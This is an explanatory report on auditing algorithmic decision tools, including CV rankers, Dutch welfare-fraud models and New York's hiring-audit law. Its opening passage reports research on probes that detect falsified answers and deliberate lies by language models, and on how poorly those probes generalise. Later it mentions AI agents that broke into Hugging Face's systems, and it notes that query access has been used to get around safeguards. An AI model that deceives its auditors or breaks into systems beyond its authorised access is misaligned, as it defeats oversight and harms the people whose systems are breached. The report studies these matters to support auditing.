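The measure was AUROC, the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen falsified answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. Auditors who saw only the yes-or-no answers scored about 0.50, regardless of how many queries or how much computing capacity they had. Seeing the raw score added 0.08 on average, the hidden layer nearest the output 0.06, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. A "yes" looks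 the same for everyone, but the early calculations still contain traces of the person's data, so a mismatch shows up there.

A black-box audit for gaps between groups can be accurate only if the answers the auditor receives are genuine. She can check them by examining the system's internals, by running the software herself, or by comparing them with the logs of real cases and the letters that affected people got. Goyal and colleagues did not test the last two methods.

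A third experiment tested how well probes detect lies by four existing language models. Access to one hidden layer improved AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A probe with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer (0.92) slightly outperformed one with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers (0.90). But the probes were trained on one kind of lie, in which the model followed an instruction to deceive. With the most data and full access, they scored 0.99 on that kind and only 0.67 on others. A test that works well in the laboratory may therefore miss forms of the problem it wasn't built to detect. None of these experiments tested for omissions, the main risk with summaries.

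The gap experiment has limits that matter for real audits. Rotterdam's fraud model used 315 variables, and a CV ranker reads free text, so results for five made-up numbers may not carry over. The simulated auditor had more than a thousand similar models with known answers to practise on, which real auditors don't have. It was also given everyone's group, while employers often don't record applicants' ethnicity. The researchers describe their results as a minimum, since a better method could achieve more with the same resources, and they say that three audit tasks cannot represent every kind of audit. They suggest extending the method to documentation and deployment logs, which are probably more useful than hidden layers for finding out what officials did with a score.

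### Selection rates and the impact ratio

An audit of the CV shortlister can start with only its outputs. Suppose 6,000 of the 10,000 applicants are men, 4,000 are women, and 5 percent of each group are qualified.

| Illustrative figures | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 6,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Shown to the recruiter | 280 | 120 | 400 |
| Qualified and shown | 140 | 60 | 200 |
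| Qualified and hidden | 160 | 140 | 300 |

The selection rate is the share of a group that the tool shows to the recruiter. It is 4.67 percent for men and 3.00 percent for women. The impact ratio divides each group's rate by that of the most-selected group, so for women it is

3.00 / 4.67 = 0.64.

New York City's hiring law requires employers to publish these ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, but it sets no minimum. Guidelines adopted by US enforcement agencies in 1978 treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method harms a group, and this tool would fall well below that threshold.

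The ratio depends on what the auditor counts as being selected. In a group of 10,000 people, the tool hides 95.3 percent of men and 97.0 percent of women, and the ratio of those rates is 0.98, which is close to parity. For the same people, the ratio of the rates at which the tool shows women and men, 3.0 and 4.7 percent, is 0.64. When only a few people get the benefit, the rate of receiving it is more informative, because a small difference in rejection rates can mean a large difference in opportunity.

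Auditors next check whether chance could explain the result. If sex made no difference, women would get about 160 of the 400 places, give or take 10. A result of 120 is 40 short, four times the typical variation, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The ratio of women's selection rate to men's is far less reliable at a small employer. With 18 male and 12 female applicants and a shortlist of four men and one woman, the ratio is 0.38. Replacing one of the men with a woman raises it to 1.00.

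A low ratio does not prove that the tool is at fault, since the men might have been better qualified. An auditor who has only the tool's outputs can't tell whether they were, because she also needs to know who was qualified.

### Error rates when only some outcomes exist

The employer knows which of the 400 applicants shown to the recruiter were qualified, because she read their CVs. Half of the men and half of the women she saw were qualified. An auditor who looked only at these applicants would report that the tool is equally accurate for both sexes.

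The tool hid 160 of the 300 qualified men (53 percent) and 140 of the 200 qualified women (70 percent) from the recruiter. It also let through 2.5 percent of unqualified men and 1.6 percent of unqualified women. A woman needed a stronger application to reach the recruiter, but the employer could not see this from the records it normally keeps.

A fraud office that investigates only flagged people has the same gap in its records. Retraining can make the gap worse, because the next version of the model learns from cases the previous one flagged.

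Even the known outcomes may be unreliable. If the recruiter saw the tool's ranking before she judged a CV, her judgment partly reflects it, and the tool will look more accurate than it is. An auditor should have other people rate the CVs without seeing the scores.

### Sampling the hidden cases

The remedy is to examine some of the hidden cases at random. For the CV shortlister it would go like this:

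1. The auditor draws 1,000 of the 9,600 hidden applicants at random.
2. She mixes in some of the shown CVs and removes the scores, so that the raters can't tell which applicants the tool rejected.
3. The raters mark each CV as qualified or not, by a standard written down beforehand.
4. She multiplies the number of qualified people among the 1,000 by 9.6, since each sampled CV stands for 9.6 hidden ones.

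With 300 qualified people among the hidden applicants, the sample should contain about 31 of them, which gives an estimate of 298. Another sample might have contained 25 or 38, so the auditor also reports a range. If *N* is the number of hidden cases, *n* the sample size and *p* the share of the sample that is qualified, the usual 95 percent range is

N × p ± 1.96 × N × √[ (p(1 − p)/n) × (1 − n/N) ].

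In this example, the range is roughly 200 to 400 lost qualified applicants. Since the recruiter saw 200 qualified applicants, the tool lost between half and two-thirds of all the qualified people who applied. The range is wide, but it is enough to show that the losses are large. Before the sample, the employer had no evidence of whether the tool had lost anyone.

A sample of 250 would take a quarter of the work but widen the range to roughly 100 to 500. Sampling more heavily just below the cut-off can narrow the range. If 200 of the 300 lost people were among the 1,600 highest-ranked hidden applicants, checking 500 of those and 500 of the remaining 8,000 would narrow it to about 215 to 385. The auditor needs the scores to do this, and must weight each sampled CV by the number of CVs it represents.

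Because qualified people are so rare among the hidden cases, even a few mistakes by raters can distort the estimate. If raters wrongly pass 1 percent of the unqualified CVs, they add about 10 people to the 31 qualified people, and the estimate rises from about 300 to about 390. The sample would also contain only about 17 qualified men and 15 qualified women, barely enough to show that the tool misses women more often. An auditor who mainly wants to test for sex discrimination should draw a larger sample.

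Reading a rejected CV does not harm the applicant, but checking welfare claimants at random harms people who have done nothing wrong. In Rotterdam, they made up about four in five of the claimants checked this way. An office can reduce the harm by limiting random checks to records it already holds, although a paper check will miss some of what an interview would find. Another way is to ensure that the findings have no consequences for applicants, as Amsterdam did when its experts re-investigated applications to test the first version of Smart Check.

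### The Rotterdam audit

The journalists who obtained Rotterdam's fraud model published their audit in 2023, after the city had stopped using it. They had the code, the model file and the training data, but the city withheld the labels showing whom it had found to have broken the rules, citing privacy. Lighthouse Reports had asked dozens of cities for similar material, and no other city gave it as much.

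Without the labels, the reporters couldn't calculate error rates, but they could test which groups the model scored high. They did this in two ways for all 315 variables. In the simple comparison, they scored the real records and counted, for example, how many men and how many women were in the top tenth of scores. In the controlled comparison for gender, they made two copies of the data, changed everyone's gender to male in one and female in the other, and scored both. Any difference between the copies' scores came from the gender variable alone.

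| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Everyone made a woman, against everyone made a man | Women 1.25 times as likely to score high-risk |
| Everyone given poor Dutch, against everyone given good Dutch | Poor Dutch speakers 2.22 times as likely |
| Everyone made a migrant mother, against everyone made a single Dutch man | Migrant mothers more than 5 times as likely |

The two methods can give different results, and the difference can help show why a group is flagged more often. Parents' share of the high-risk group was about 1.7 times their share of the data. When the reporters changed only whether a person had a child, the factor fell to 1.09, so most of the excess came from other facts that tend to go with having children, such as past relationships. An auditor with only a list of flagged people would have seen the 1.7 but could not have separated the causes.

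The training data showed that the model scored young claimants on the basis of very few examples, which no number of queries could have revealed. Age affected scores more than any other variable, and young people got the highest scores. But only 52 of the 12,707 people in the data were under 27, while a representative sample would have had about 880.

The same data weakened other parts of the audit. About half of the people in it were labeled as fraud cases, compared with 21 percent of claimants whom the city had investigated at random, so scores were higher than they would have been among ordinary claimants. The reporters repeated their tests with other thresholds and with artificial records, and the results mostly held. The controlled comparison also creates some unlikely people, such as a pensioner with a small child. A high flag rate for a group does not establish that the flags were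 wrong, since the group may break the rules more often. To check whether they were wrong, the reporters would have needed the missing labels, preferably from the random checks.

Rotterdam's developers had written a script to test whether the model over-selected people by gender, age, district or relationship status. The city confirmed that nobody had used the script, but said other internal checks had found similar bias. It accepted the reporters' overall findings.

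### The Amsterdam audit

Soon after a records request in January 2023, Amsterdam released the kind of material Rotterdam had withheld: the code, the documentation and several versions of Smart Check. Data protection law stopped the city from sharing how the model had scored real applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how the reporters instead wrote their own tests and sent the test code to city officials, who ran it on the real data and returned only totals.

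The totals came as confusion matrices, tables that count correct and wrong flags and non-flags. The city supplied them for groups defined by sex, age, citizenship and parenthood, from training, a trial on past applications, and the live pilot. They covered the model before and after the city tried to remove its bias. The reporters could therefore track a given error rate through the project, which they couldn't do in Rotterdam.

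The first version flagged 53 percent of non-Dutch applicants and 35 percent of Dutch ones. The city had chosen to judge fairness by the false positive share, the proportion of everyone in a group whom the model wrongly flags. This share was 17.7 percent for non-Dutch applicants and 13.7 percent for Dutch ones. The model wrongly flagged applicants with a non-Western nationality at almost twice the rate of those with a Western one.

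To correct this, the city retrained the model with different weights. It gave less weight to non-Western applicants who had really needed investigation and more to those who had not, and did the reverse for Western applicants. According to Lighthouse Reports, the difference in false positive shares by nationality almost disappeared on the trial data. But full-time parents, whom the model already wrongly flagged more often than other people, fared worse than before. The difference between nationalities in the share of flags that were wrong also grew. Some conflict of this kind is unavoidable, because no imperfect model can equalise all of these error rates at once if one group's applications really do need investigating more often.

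The improvement did not carry over to the live pilot. The model now wrongly flagged applicants with Dutch nationality more often than others, and women 22 percent more often than men. It also led to more investigations, although the city had built it to produce fewer. The reporters could show that the correction had failed, but they could not show why.

Before the pilot, Amsterdam also measured its caseworkers' errors, which is unusual. According to the Pulitzer Center, the caseworkers too were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. An audit of the model alone would have missed the biases in the process it was meant to replace, and the city returned to that process when it ended the project. During the pilot, the city could no longer make this comparison because the model did all of the first screening.

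| | Rotterdam | Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|
| Code and model | Yes | Yes, in several versions |
| Individual records | Yes, by accident | No |
| Outcomes by group | No | Yes, as totals |
| Main result | Which traits raised a score | Who bore the wrong flags, before and after the correction |
| Main weakness | Could not tell right flags from wrong ones | Had to trust the city's calculations |

Lighthouse acknowledged that the city could have sent false totals. It saw no sign of this, and the results largely matched internal reports that the city had not published. Poor records can also mislead an auditor, even when the organisation is honest, and Lighthouse was more concerned that officials could not fully reproduce their own earlier figures. The differences were too large to be rounding errors.

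In the trial on past applications, experts re-investigated only those the model had flagged. The tables counted the model as right on an unflagged application if caseworkers had also seen no need to investigate it, so a mistake that both missed would appear as a success.

### Who may demand access

Both audits were possible only because the cities cooperated, at least in the end. EU law now gives some bodies the right to require cooperation.

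**Regulators.** Each EU member state appoints market surveillance authorities to enforce the AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Article 74*, they can demand full access to a high-risk system's documentation and to the data used to train, validate and test it, including by remote connection. They can get the source code only if they need it to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements and tests based on the data and documents have proved insufficient. For asylum, policing and court systems, the authority must be the data protection regulator or a body with similar independence. For banks, it is normally the financial supervisor.

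Putting source code last fits the evidence from Goyal and colleagues on group gaps, which auditors can measure from outputs. It fits less well when a regulator suspects that the provider has falsified its answers, because she then needs to see inside the model from the start. The access rules also concentrate on what the provider holds. To test how officials use a score, the regulator needs the agency's logs and decisions, which she has to obtain through her general powers to request information and inspect premises. The right to data sets covers only high-risk systems, so for a summariser that its provider has classed as preparatory, the regulator's first document is the provider's own assessment.

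The EU's AI Office has stronger powers over the systems it supervises, mainly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It can enter and seal premises, question staff, appoint outside auditors to help, and order the company to preserve data and provide access and explanations. A company that refuses an inspection order can face a daily penalty of up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover.

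**Equality bodies** are the national authorities that handle discrimination complaints. Under Article 77 of the AI Act as first enacted, they and other fundamental rights authorities could ask for the documents that the Act requires. The European Parliament and Council changed this procedure in July 2026. An equality body now sends its request to the market surveillance authority, which must grant access to what the body needs for its work and, if necessary, obtain the material from the provider or deployer.

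If 40 women complain to an equality body about the CV shortlister, the body can ask the market surveillance authority for the vendor's bias tests and the employer's records of use. Because the request goes through the authority, it competes with the authority's other work, and the law requires a response "without undue delay" but sets no number of days. But the authority has the technical staff and inspection powers, and a vendor that might ignore a small equality body has more reason to answer its regulator. The amendment does not affect any right the equality body has under other laws to ask companies directly. If the documents don't settle the matter, Article 77 lets the equality body ask the authority to organise a technical test of the system.

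Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, comes closest to giving researchers a general right of access, but it covers few systems that prepare decisions. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), it applies only to very large online platforms and search engines, and only to research on systemic risks. A researcher might use it to study how a large professional network ranks job candidates, but could not use it to study a welfare agency's fraud score or a CV tool that a vendor sells to employers.

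The procedure is demanding even where it applies. A researcher applies to a national coordinator, such as Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. According to the regulator's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), she must show, among other things, that the access is necessary and proportionate to her research, and she may use the data only for that research. If the coordinator approves the request, it sends it to the platform. The platform may suggest how to provide the data, but under the European Union's detailed rules the coordinator decides.

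This process opened in October 2025. By 19 May 2026, coordinators had received 49 applications (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026), but no researcher had obtained any data (Brandstätter, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026). The delay may be partly because the procedure was new and the coordinators were still writing guidance for it. Seven months is still a long wait for a researcher studying a ranking system that its owner may update every few weeks.

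Other outsiders depend on court orders or public records laws. Using those laws took Lighthouse nearly two years in Rotterdam, and they do not normally apply to private employers.

### Trade secrets and privacy

Vendors have a reasonable case for withholding some things. A competitor with the model file could copy years of work. Goyal and colleagues note that people have used ordinary query access to copy models, extract training data and find ways around safeguards. A fraud office also worries that claimants will learn which facts to fake.

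These arguments are strongest against publication and weaker against giving access to an auditor who is bound to secrecy. For many questions, she doesn't need the secret. She can calculate an impact ratio from a list of who was shown and who was hidden, and nobody could rebuild the formula from that list. She needs the secret more to explain a disparity than to detect one, so she can ask for more access after simpler tests have shown a disparity.

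Privacy is a harder problem, because the most useful data are about the people the audit should protect. Testing for ethnic bias requires data on applicants' ethnicity, which EU law treats as specially sensitive. Article 4a, which the July 2026 regulation added to the AI Act, lets providers and deployers use such data to find and correct bias if other data aren't sufficient. They must secure the data, give nobody else access, and delete the data once they have corrected the bias. The ban on access by others seems to prevent an employer from using Article 4a to give the records to an outside auditor. It may not stop the employer from running the auditor's code and sending the auditor the totals, as Amsterdam did.

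Totals can also expose people. If only one woman over 60 applied, a table of results by age and sex reveals to anyone who knows she applied whether the tool showed her to the recruiter. Leaving out small groups protects them, but then nobody tests whether the tool treats them fairly.

Secure on-site inspection overcomes many of these objections. The auditor works on the organisation's premises, or through a secure connection to its computers, and runs her own tests on the real model and real cases. She takes away only results that both sides have checked for secrets and personal details. Unlike in the Amsterdam arrangement, she can watch the tests run, which makes false totals harder to produce. Courts have accepted a similar compromise, letting an expert study the software behind COMPAS, the American reoffending score, under a confidentiality order.

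How much an audit can reveal depends on the terms of access. After AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, three outside researchers investigated at OpenAI's offices for six days. Goyal and colleagues point out that the investigation could cover only seven questions agreed in advance, that the researchers could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. An employer could impose the same terms on an auditor of its CV tool, who might then see the selection rates but not the hidden applicants.

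A better agreement would let the auditor choose her own sample and publish any result that contains no personal data or trade secrets. Somebody other than the organisation would settle disputes about what counts as secret. The agreement should also guard against the organisation showing her a different model from the one in use. She can compute a digital fingerprint of the model file, a short code that changes if anything in the file does, and compare it with the fingerprint in the logs of live cases. This takes minutes, but it works only if the organisation has been recording the fingerprints all along.

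## Who the auditors are and who pays them

An auditor with full access can still write a misleading report. She has a reason to do so if the company under audit chose her, pays her and can replace her next year.

### Kinds of auditor

| Auditor | Usual access | Who pays | Who can read the report | Who must act on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Everything the organisation holds | The organisation | Managers, and regulators on request | Nobody, unless managers decide to |
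| Firm hired by the provider or deployer | What the contract allows | The client | The client, and the public if a law requires a summary | Usually nobody |
| Regulator | What the law lets it demand | Taxpayers, or a levy on the industry | The regulator and the company, sometimes the public | The company, if the regulator issues an order |
| Audit office | Records and staff of public bodies | Taxpayers | Parliament or council, and the public | The audited body usually has to reply but not to comply |
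| Researchers | Public material, their own tests, and what organisations agree to share | Universities and grants | The public | Nobody |
| Journalists | Records requests, leaks and voluntary cooperation | Newsrooms and foundations | The public | Nobody |

Internal teams have the best access to the systems they audit, but their managers can ignore them. Rotterdam's developers wrote a script to test their fraud model for bias, and nobody used it. Under the EU's AI Act, providers will still assess their own systems for nearly all the sensitive uses the Act lists, and only some biometric systems will need assessment by an outside body.

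A client that hires an auditor also decides what the auditor examines and when. Amsterdam paid Deloitte to review Smart Check before the pilot, so the review could not cover the bias against women and Dutch nationals that appeared in live use.

Audit offices are more independent of the bodies they examine, and they can look at how officials use a system as well as at the software. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit tested nine government algorithms against a published set of requirements, and three met all the basic ones. Its broader 2024 survey counted 433 AI systems but relied on what agencies reported. It found that agencies had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems.

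In August 2026, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, examined New York City's use of AI. According to City & State New York (2026), the Comptroller criticised the city for relying on its agencies to report their own tools. The city replied that its latest annual report had listed a record number of tools. This doesn't answer the criticism, because a longer list can still omit tools that agencies fail to report. According to Public Personnel Law (2025), the Comptroller's 2025 audit of state agencies found that the agencies' understanding of their responsibilities differed from the state's eight-page AI policy, which requires them to assess risks.

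Researchers and journalists choose their own questions but often have to negotiate for access. The only outside investigation after the break-in at Hugging Face took place at OpenAI in 2026, where three researchers had six days and seven agreed questions. Goyal and colleagues add that California's reporting law did not require OpenAI to report the incident, because the law covers only a narrow class of "critical safety incidents".

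### The Gujarat trial

The strongest evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from factories in India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with Gujarat's state pollution regulator, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996 Gujarat has required industrial plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. In one part of the scheme, a private firm visits the plant in three seasons, measures its air and water pollution, and sends a report to the plant and the regulator. The plant chooses and pays the firm.

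The rules already included several safeguards that people often propose for auditors. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate. But plants that reported a payment paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, cost roughly 40,000. Auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200). Many auditors were evidently not taking all the samples at those prices.

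The researchers studied all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to submit these audits. They randomly chose 233 for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
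3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the audit. Auditors knew the odds of a re-inspection.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-inspections. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

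Late in the second year, the colleges also re-inspected a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors at these plants had falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings fell just below it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, 15 of them in the second year. They reported more truthfully at the plants under the new system, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest firms.

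About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. The dirtiest plants improved most. They had the most to lose from an accurate report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for plants far above the limit.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package and cannot say how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants still choose their auditors, an audit firm benefits from a reputation for leniency even when someone occasionally checks its work. If the fee rises without checks, auditors can keep the extra money and skip the sampling. The higher fee alone probably does not explain the results, because taking and analysing the samples cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees and the new fee was only 21,000 rupees above the old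 average.

### How far the result applies to AI

An employer that hires a firm to test its CV ranker creates the same conflict of interest as a plant that hires its own pollution auditor. Assigning auditors at random and paying them from a common fund would address it in the same way. Whether re-inspection would work as well depends on what the auditor measures.

A pollution reading has a right answer, which a second team can check at the same outlet. Similarly, two auditors with the same records should get the same impact ratio. But if an auditor asks raters how many of the applicants a tool rejected were qualified, a second set of raters may honestly disagree. Paying auditors for matching the second result might then lead them to guess what most raters would say.

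The engineering colleges also took their own samples, whereas an AI auditor often works with data that the organisation has prepared. If an employer deletes 200 rejected women from its records before handing them over, the auditor and the person who re-checks her work will report the same wrong ratio. For a re-inspection to be useful, the inspector would have to draw records directly from the logs. The organisation would also have to keep the audited version of the model, since a vendor might update it before the re-inspection.

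The fall in pollution may be the hardest result to repeat for AI audits, because Gujarat had legal limits and a regulator that often penalised plants for exceeding them. Where the law sets no limit for an AI system, an employer can receive an accurate but unfavourable report and change nothing.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial hiring tools, and its law has the same basic payment arrangement as Gujarat's old system. New York City Council's *Int. No. 1894-A* (2021) bars employers from using a covered tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must post a summary of the results on their websites before using the tool. At least ten business days before using it, they must also tell candidates who live in the city that they will use it and which qualifications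 and characteristics it assesses. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

The audit reports impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. Fortune (2021) reported a critic's objection that this leaves out age and disability, where bias can be harder to detect.

The employer hires and pays the auditor, who must have no financial stake in the company or the audit's outcome. The fee does not count as a stake, although the hope of being hired again could influence an auditor, as it did in Gujarat. The auditor also depends on the vendor, because most employers lease their tools and neither they nor the auditor can normally see the model or its training data.

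#### Choice of data

The law does not specify which data the auditor must use. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), a paper from an auditing firm, warns that a company could use data from any place or period. The firm suspects from the population figures in some published audits that the data did not come from New York. It recommends that the law require data from the previous 12 months and from hiring relevant to the city.

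Combining data from different jobs can also hide unequal selection rates. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for an engineering job, and the tool selects 100 of the men and 50 of the women. For an office job with the same number of applicants, it selects 50 men and 100 women. Each job has an impact ratio of 0.5, but the tool has selected 150 men and 150 women overall, so the combined ratio is a perfect 1.0. A Stanford study, reported in Dunham's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (2026), found that hiring tools can pass bias audits while still discriminating by race and role.

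An employer may be able to get a reassuring audit from an honest auditor by choosing the data the auditor analyzes.

#### What 155 students found

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) asked 155 students to act as job seekers and look for the required documents from 391 employers, about five months after enforcement began. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, about 5 percent, and notices to candidates from 13, about 3 percent.

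The other employers did not necessarily break the law. An employer might use no such tool, might send its notices by email, or might have hidden its report on an obscure page of its website. It might also have decided that the law did not cover its tool, since coverage depends on how much weight the employer gives the output. Outsiders can't check that decision. The researchers call it "null compliance" when outsiders can't tell whether a missing report is a violation.

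Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above the traditional 0.8 threshold. The tools may have treated groups that evenly, but employers with poor results also had good reason not to publish them. Fines run to $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for a full year of one continuing violation, while a discrimination case could cost much more. An employer with a low ratio might reasonably decide to risk the fine, especially if it thought nobody would notice.

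The law does not require an employer to fix a tool that performs badly. It relies on candidates to avoid employers with poor results and on employers to care about their reputation. The 18 reports were on 18 different websites with no central list, so candidates had little to compare.

#### The Comptroller's audit

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. DCWP testified to the City Council that it was not an expert in AI or discrimination and that the administration that introduced the law had given it no new resources.

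In December 2025 the State Comptroller published an audit of DCWP's work between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called the enforcement system "ineffective". They phoned the city's information line with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75 percent of the calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. DCWP received only two complaints about such tools in the whole period, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026). That number is a poor measure of how many employers broke the law, since candidates rarely know that a tool has screened them and most test complaints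 never reached DCWP.

DCWP had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the auditor's independence, the data and how the company had posted its results, among other things. None has gone to a hearing, and one company may account for several, but the size of the gap suggests that DCWP's review was superficial. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Neither review could detect employers that had published no audit, because all 32 companies had published one.

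DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to consult the technology office, ask for demonstrations of tools and keep better records. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. The Comptroller could not make DCWP look for employers that stay silent. Timko and Schmidt work for a firm that sells these bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, but DLA Piper's account matches theirs on the main findings.

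#### Changes in 2026

The law has not changed, but the agency that enforces it has. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes DCWP's first ten months under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. DCWP now has more money and staff and a new Research and Analytics Division. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. More staff may help with the reviews that DCWP did badly, but will not by themselves show which employers have wrongly decided that the law doesn't apply to them.

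A bill from May 2026 would create an AI oversight office inside DCWP to receive complaints and recommend enforcement. intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026) lists it as still in committee.

A New York State law signed in December 2025 states expressly that an employment practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, even without intent to discriminate. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* points out that, although New York City guidance does not require employers to act on an audit, an employer who keeps using a tool after seeing a poor result now runs a clearer legal risk. This might push employers to fix their tools. It might also push them to avoid audits or publish less, because the city's law can require them to post figures that a rejected candidate could use against them in court.

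### Accreditation, random assignment and pooled fees

Reformers could change who qualifies as an auditor, who chooses the auditor, or where the fee comes from. Accreditation is the most familiar option. After a series of accounting scandals, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 put the auditors of American public companies under a private, non-profit body that decides who may audit, investigates auditors and sets fines. Three former heads of the US financial regulator also wanted companies to change auditors at regular intervals, but the Act did not require it. A similar body could oversee AI auditors. One commenter on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* asked the city to regulate auditors as well as employers.

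Accreditation can keep out people who lack the skills, but in Gujarat it did not make qualified people honest. A simple calculation shows why it needs support from the other two reforms. Suppose an honest but unfavourable report lowers an auditor's chance of being rehired by *q*, and the client's future business is worth *V*. A false report also saves the auditor the cost of doing the work properly, *S*. The chance that a re-inspection exposes it is *b*, and exposure would cost the auditor *W*, for instance because she loses her accreditation. Ignoring her conscience, a false report pays when

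qV + S > bW.

In this example *q* is 50 percent, *V* is $60,000, *S* is $10,000 and *W* is $100,000. A re-inspection always exposes a false report.

| Arrangement | Gain from a false report | Expected cost of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Client chooses the auditor, no re-inspections | $40,000 | $0 |
| Client chooses, 20% re-inspected | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| Random assignment, no re-inspections | $10,000 | $0 |
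| Random assignment, 20% re-inspected | $10,000 | $20,000 |

The auditor makes more money by being honest only in the last row. With random assignment, the report has no effect on whether the auditor gets more work, so *q* falls to zero, but an unchecked auditor can still save money by skipping the work. With re-inspection alone, the auditor still wants to please the client. If the client chooses the auditor, re-inspection would have to happen more than 40 percent of the time to make honesty more profitable. The calculation leaves out bribes, which random assignment makes harder to arrange but does not prevent.

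Under a pooled fee, each employer or vendor would pay into a fund that hires the auditors. The Gujarat trial supports payment from a central pool, but the researchers raised the money themselves, so plants under the new system did not have to pay for their audits. Nobody tested whether plants would have accepted a levy or lobbied against it.

#### Cost and scarce skills

Re-inspections raise the cost. If 300 employers each needed a $20,000 audit and the fund repeated one in five at the same price, the total would rise from $6 million to $7.2 million, or $24,000 per employer. The increase would be larger if current prices are low because some auditors do little work. Gujarat's new fee was almost 90 percent above the old average, even without the cost of re-inspections. For a small employer that fills a few jobs a year, even $20,000 might be more than the tool saves.

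Auditing each tool once and sharing the cost among its users would be cheaper. But the same tool can produce different ratios for different employers, depending on who applies and where the employer sets the threshold. A fund could audit the tool centrally and then test its use at a random sample of employers, which would at least give the other employers a reason to keep proper records.

A shortage of skilled auditors may limit such a scheme more than a shortage of money. In Gujarat more auditors volunteered for the new system than it could use, and their work followed standard procedures. AI audits have no comparable standard, and an auditor who can test a CV ranker may know little about benefit fraud or asylum summaries, so random assignment could send her to a system she does not understand. If only three firms can inspect a certain kind of model, and they also want consulting work from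 its vendor, choosing among them at random does little to prevent a conflict of interest unless the scheme forbids such work. DCWP's difficulties suggest that the body running the scheme would need technical staff too.

Not every audit needs rare skills, however. Goyal and colleagues contrast a small group of evaluators who have deep access inside companies with a larger group of outside auditors who have more independence but less access. Measuring selection rates requires only a system's outputs, so auditors could be randomly assigned to that work from a large accredited pool. The few specialists who can look inside a model could focus on cases where the first auditor's figures do not match the organisation's logs.

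## What happens after a fault is found

After an audit shows that a fraud model flagged the wrong people, the agency still has to undo the model's effects, including by repaying people who lost money. By then, the model may have affected thousands of decisions that different officials signed.

### The stages of correction

A full correction has five stages:

1. **Stopping the system.** The agency stops using the output, including in cases already under way. Switching off the model is not enough if investigators are still working through last month's list.
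2. **Finding everyone affected.** Staff rerun old cases through a corrected version and list the people whose result changes. They need the old data and the version of the model that scored each person.
3. **Reopening decisions.** Someone who cannot see the old score looks at each case again, and the agency gathers the evidence.
4. **Compensating people.** The agency refunds what it took and pays for what followed, such as rent arrears or a debt collector's fees.
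5. **Sanctioning those responsible.** A regulator fines the company, the agency ends the contract, or managers face discipline.

The second stage often fails because records are missing. Under the AI Act, an agency may delete a high-risk system's logs after six months unless another law requires otherwise, and faults can last far longer. Cases that no person saw are even harder to correct. If a recruiter never saw an applicant's CV, there is no considered decision to reopen, and someone else now has the job, so money may be the only remedy.

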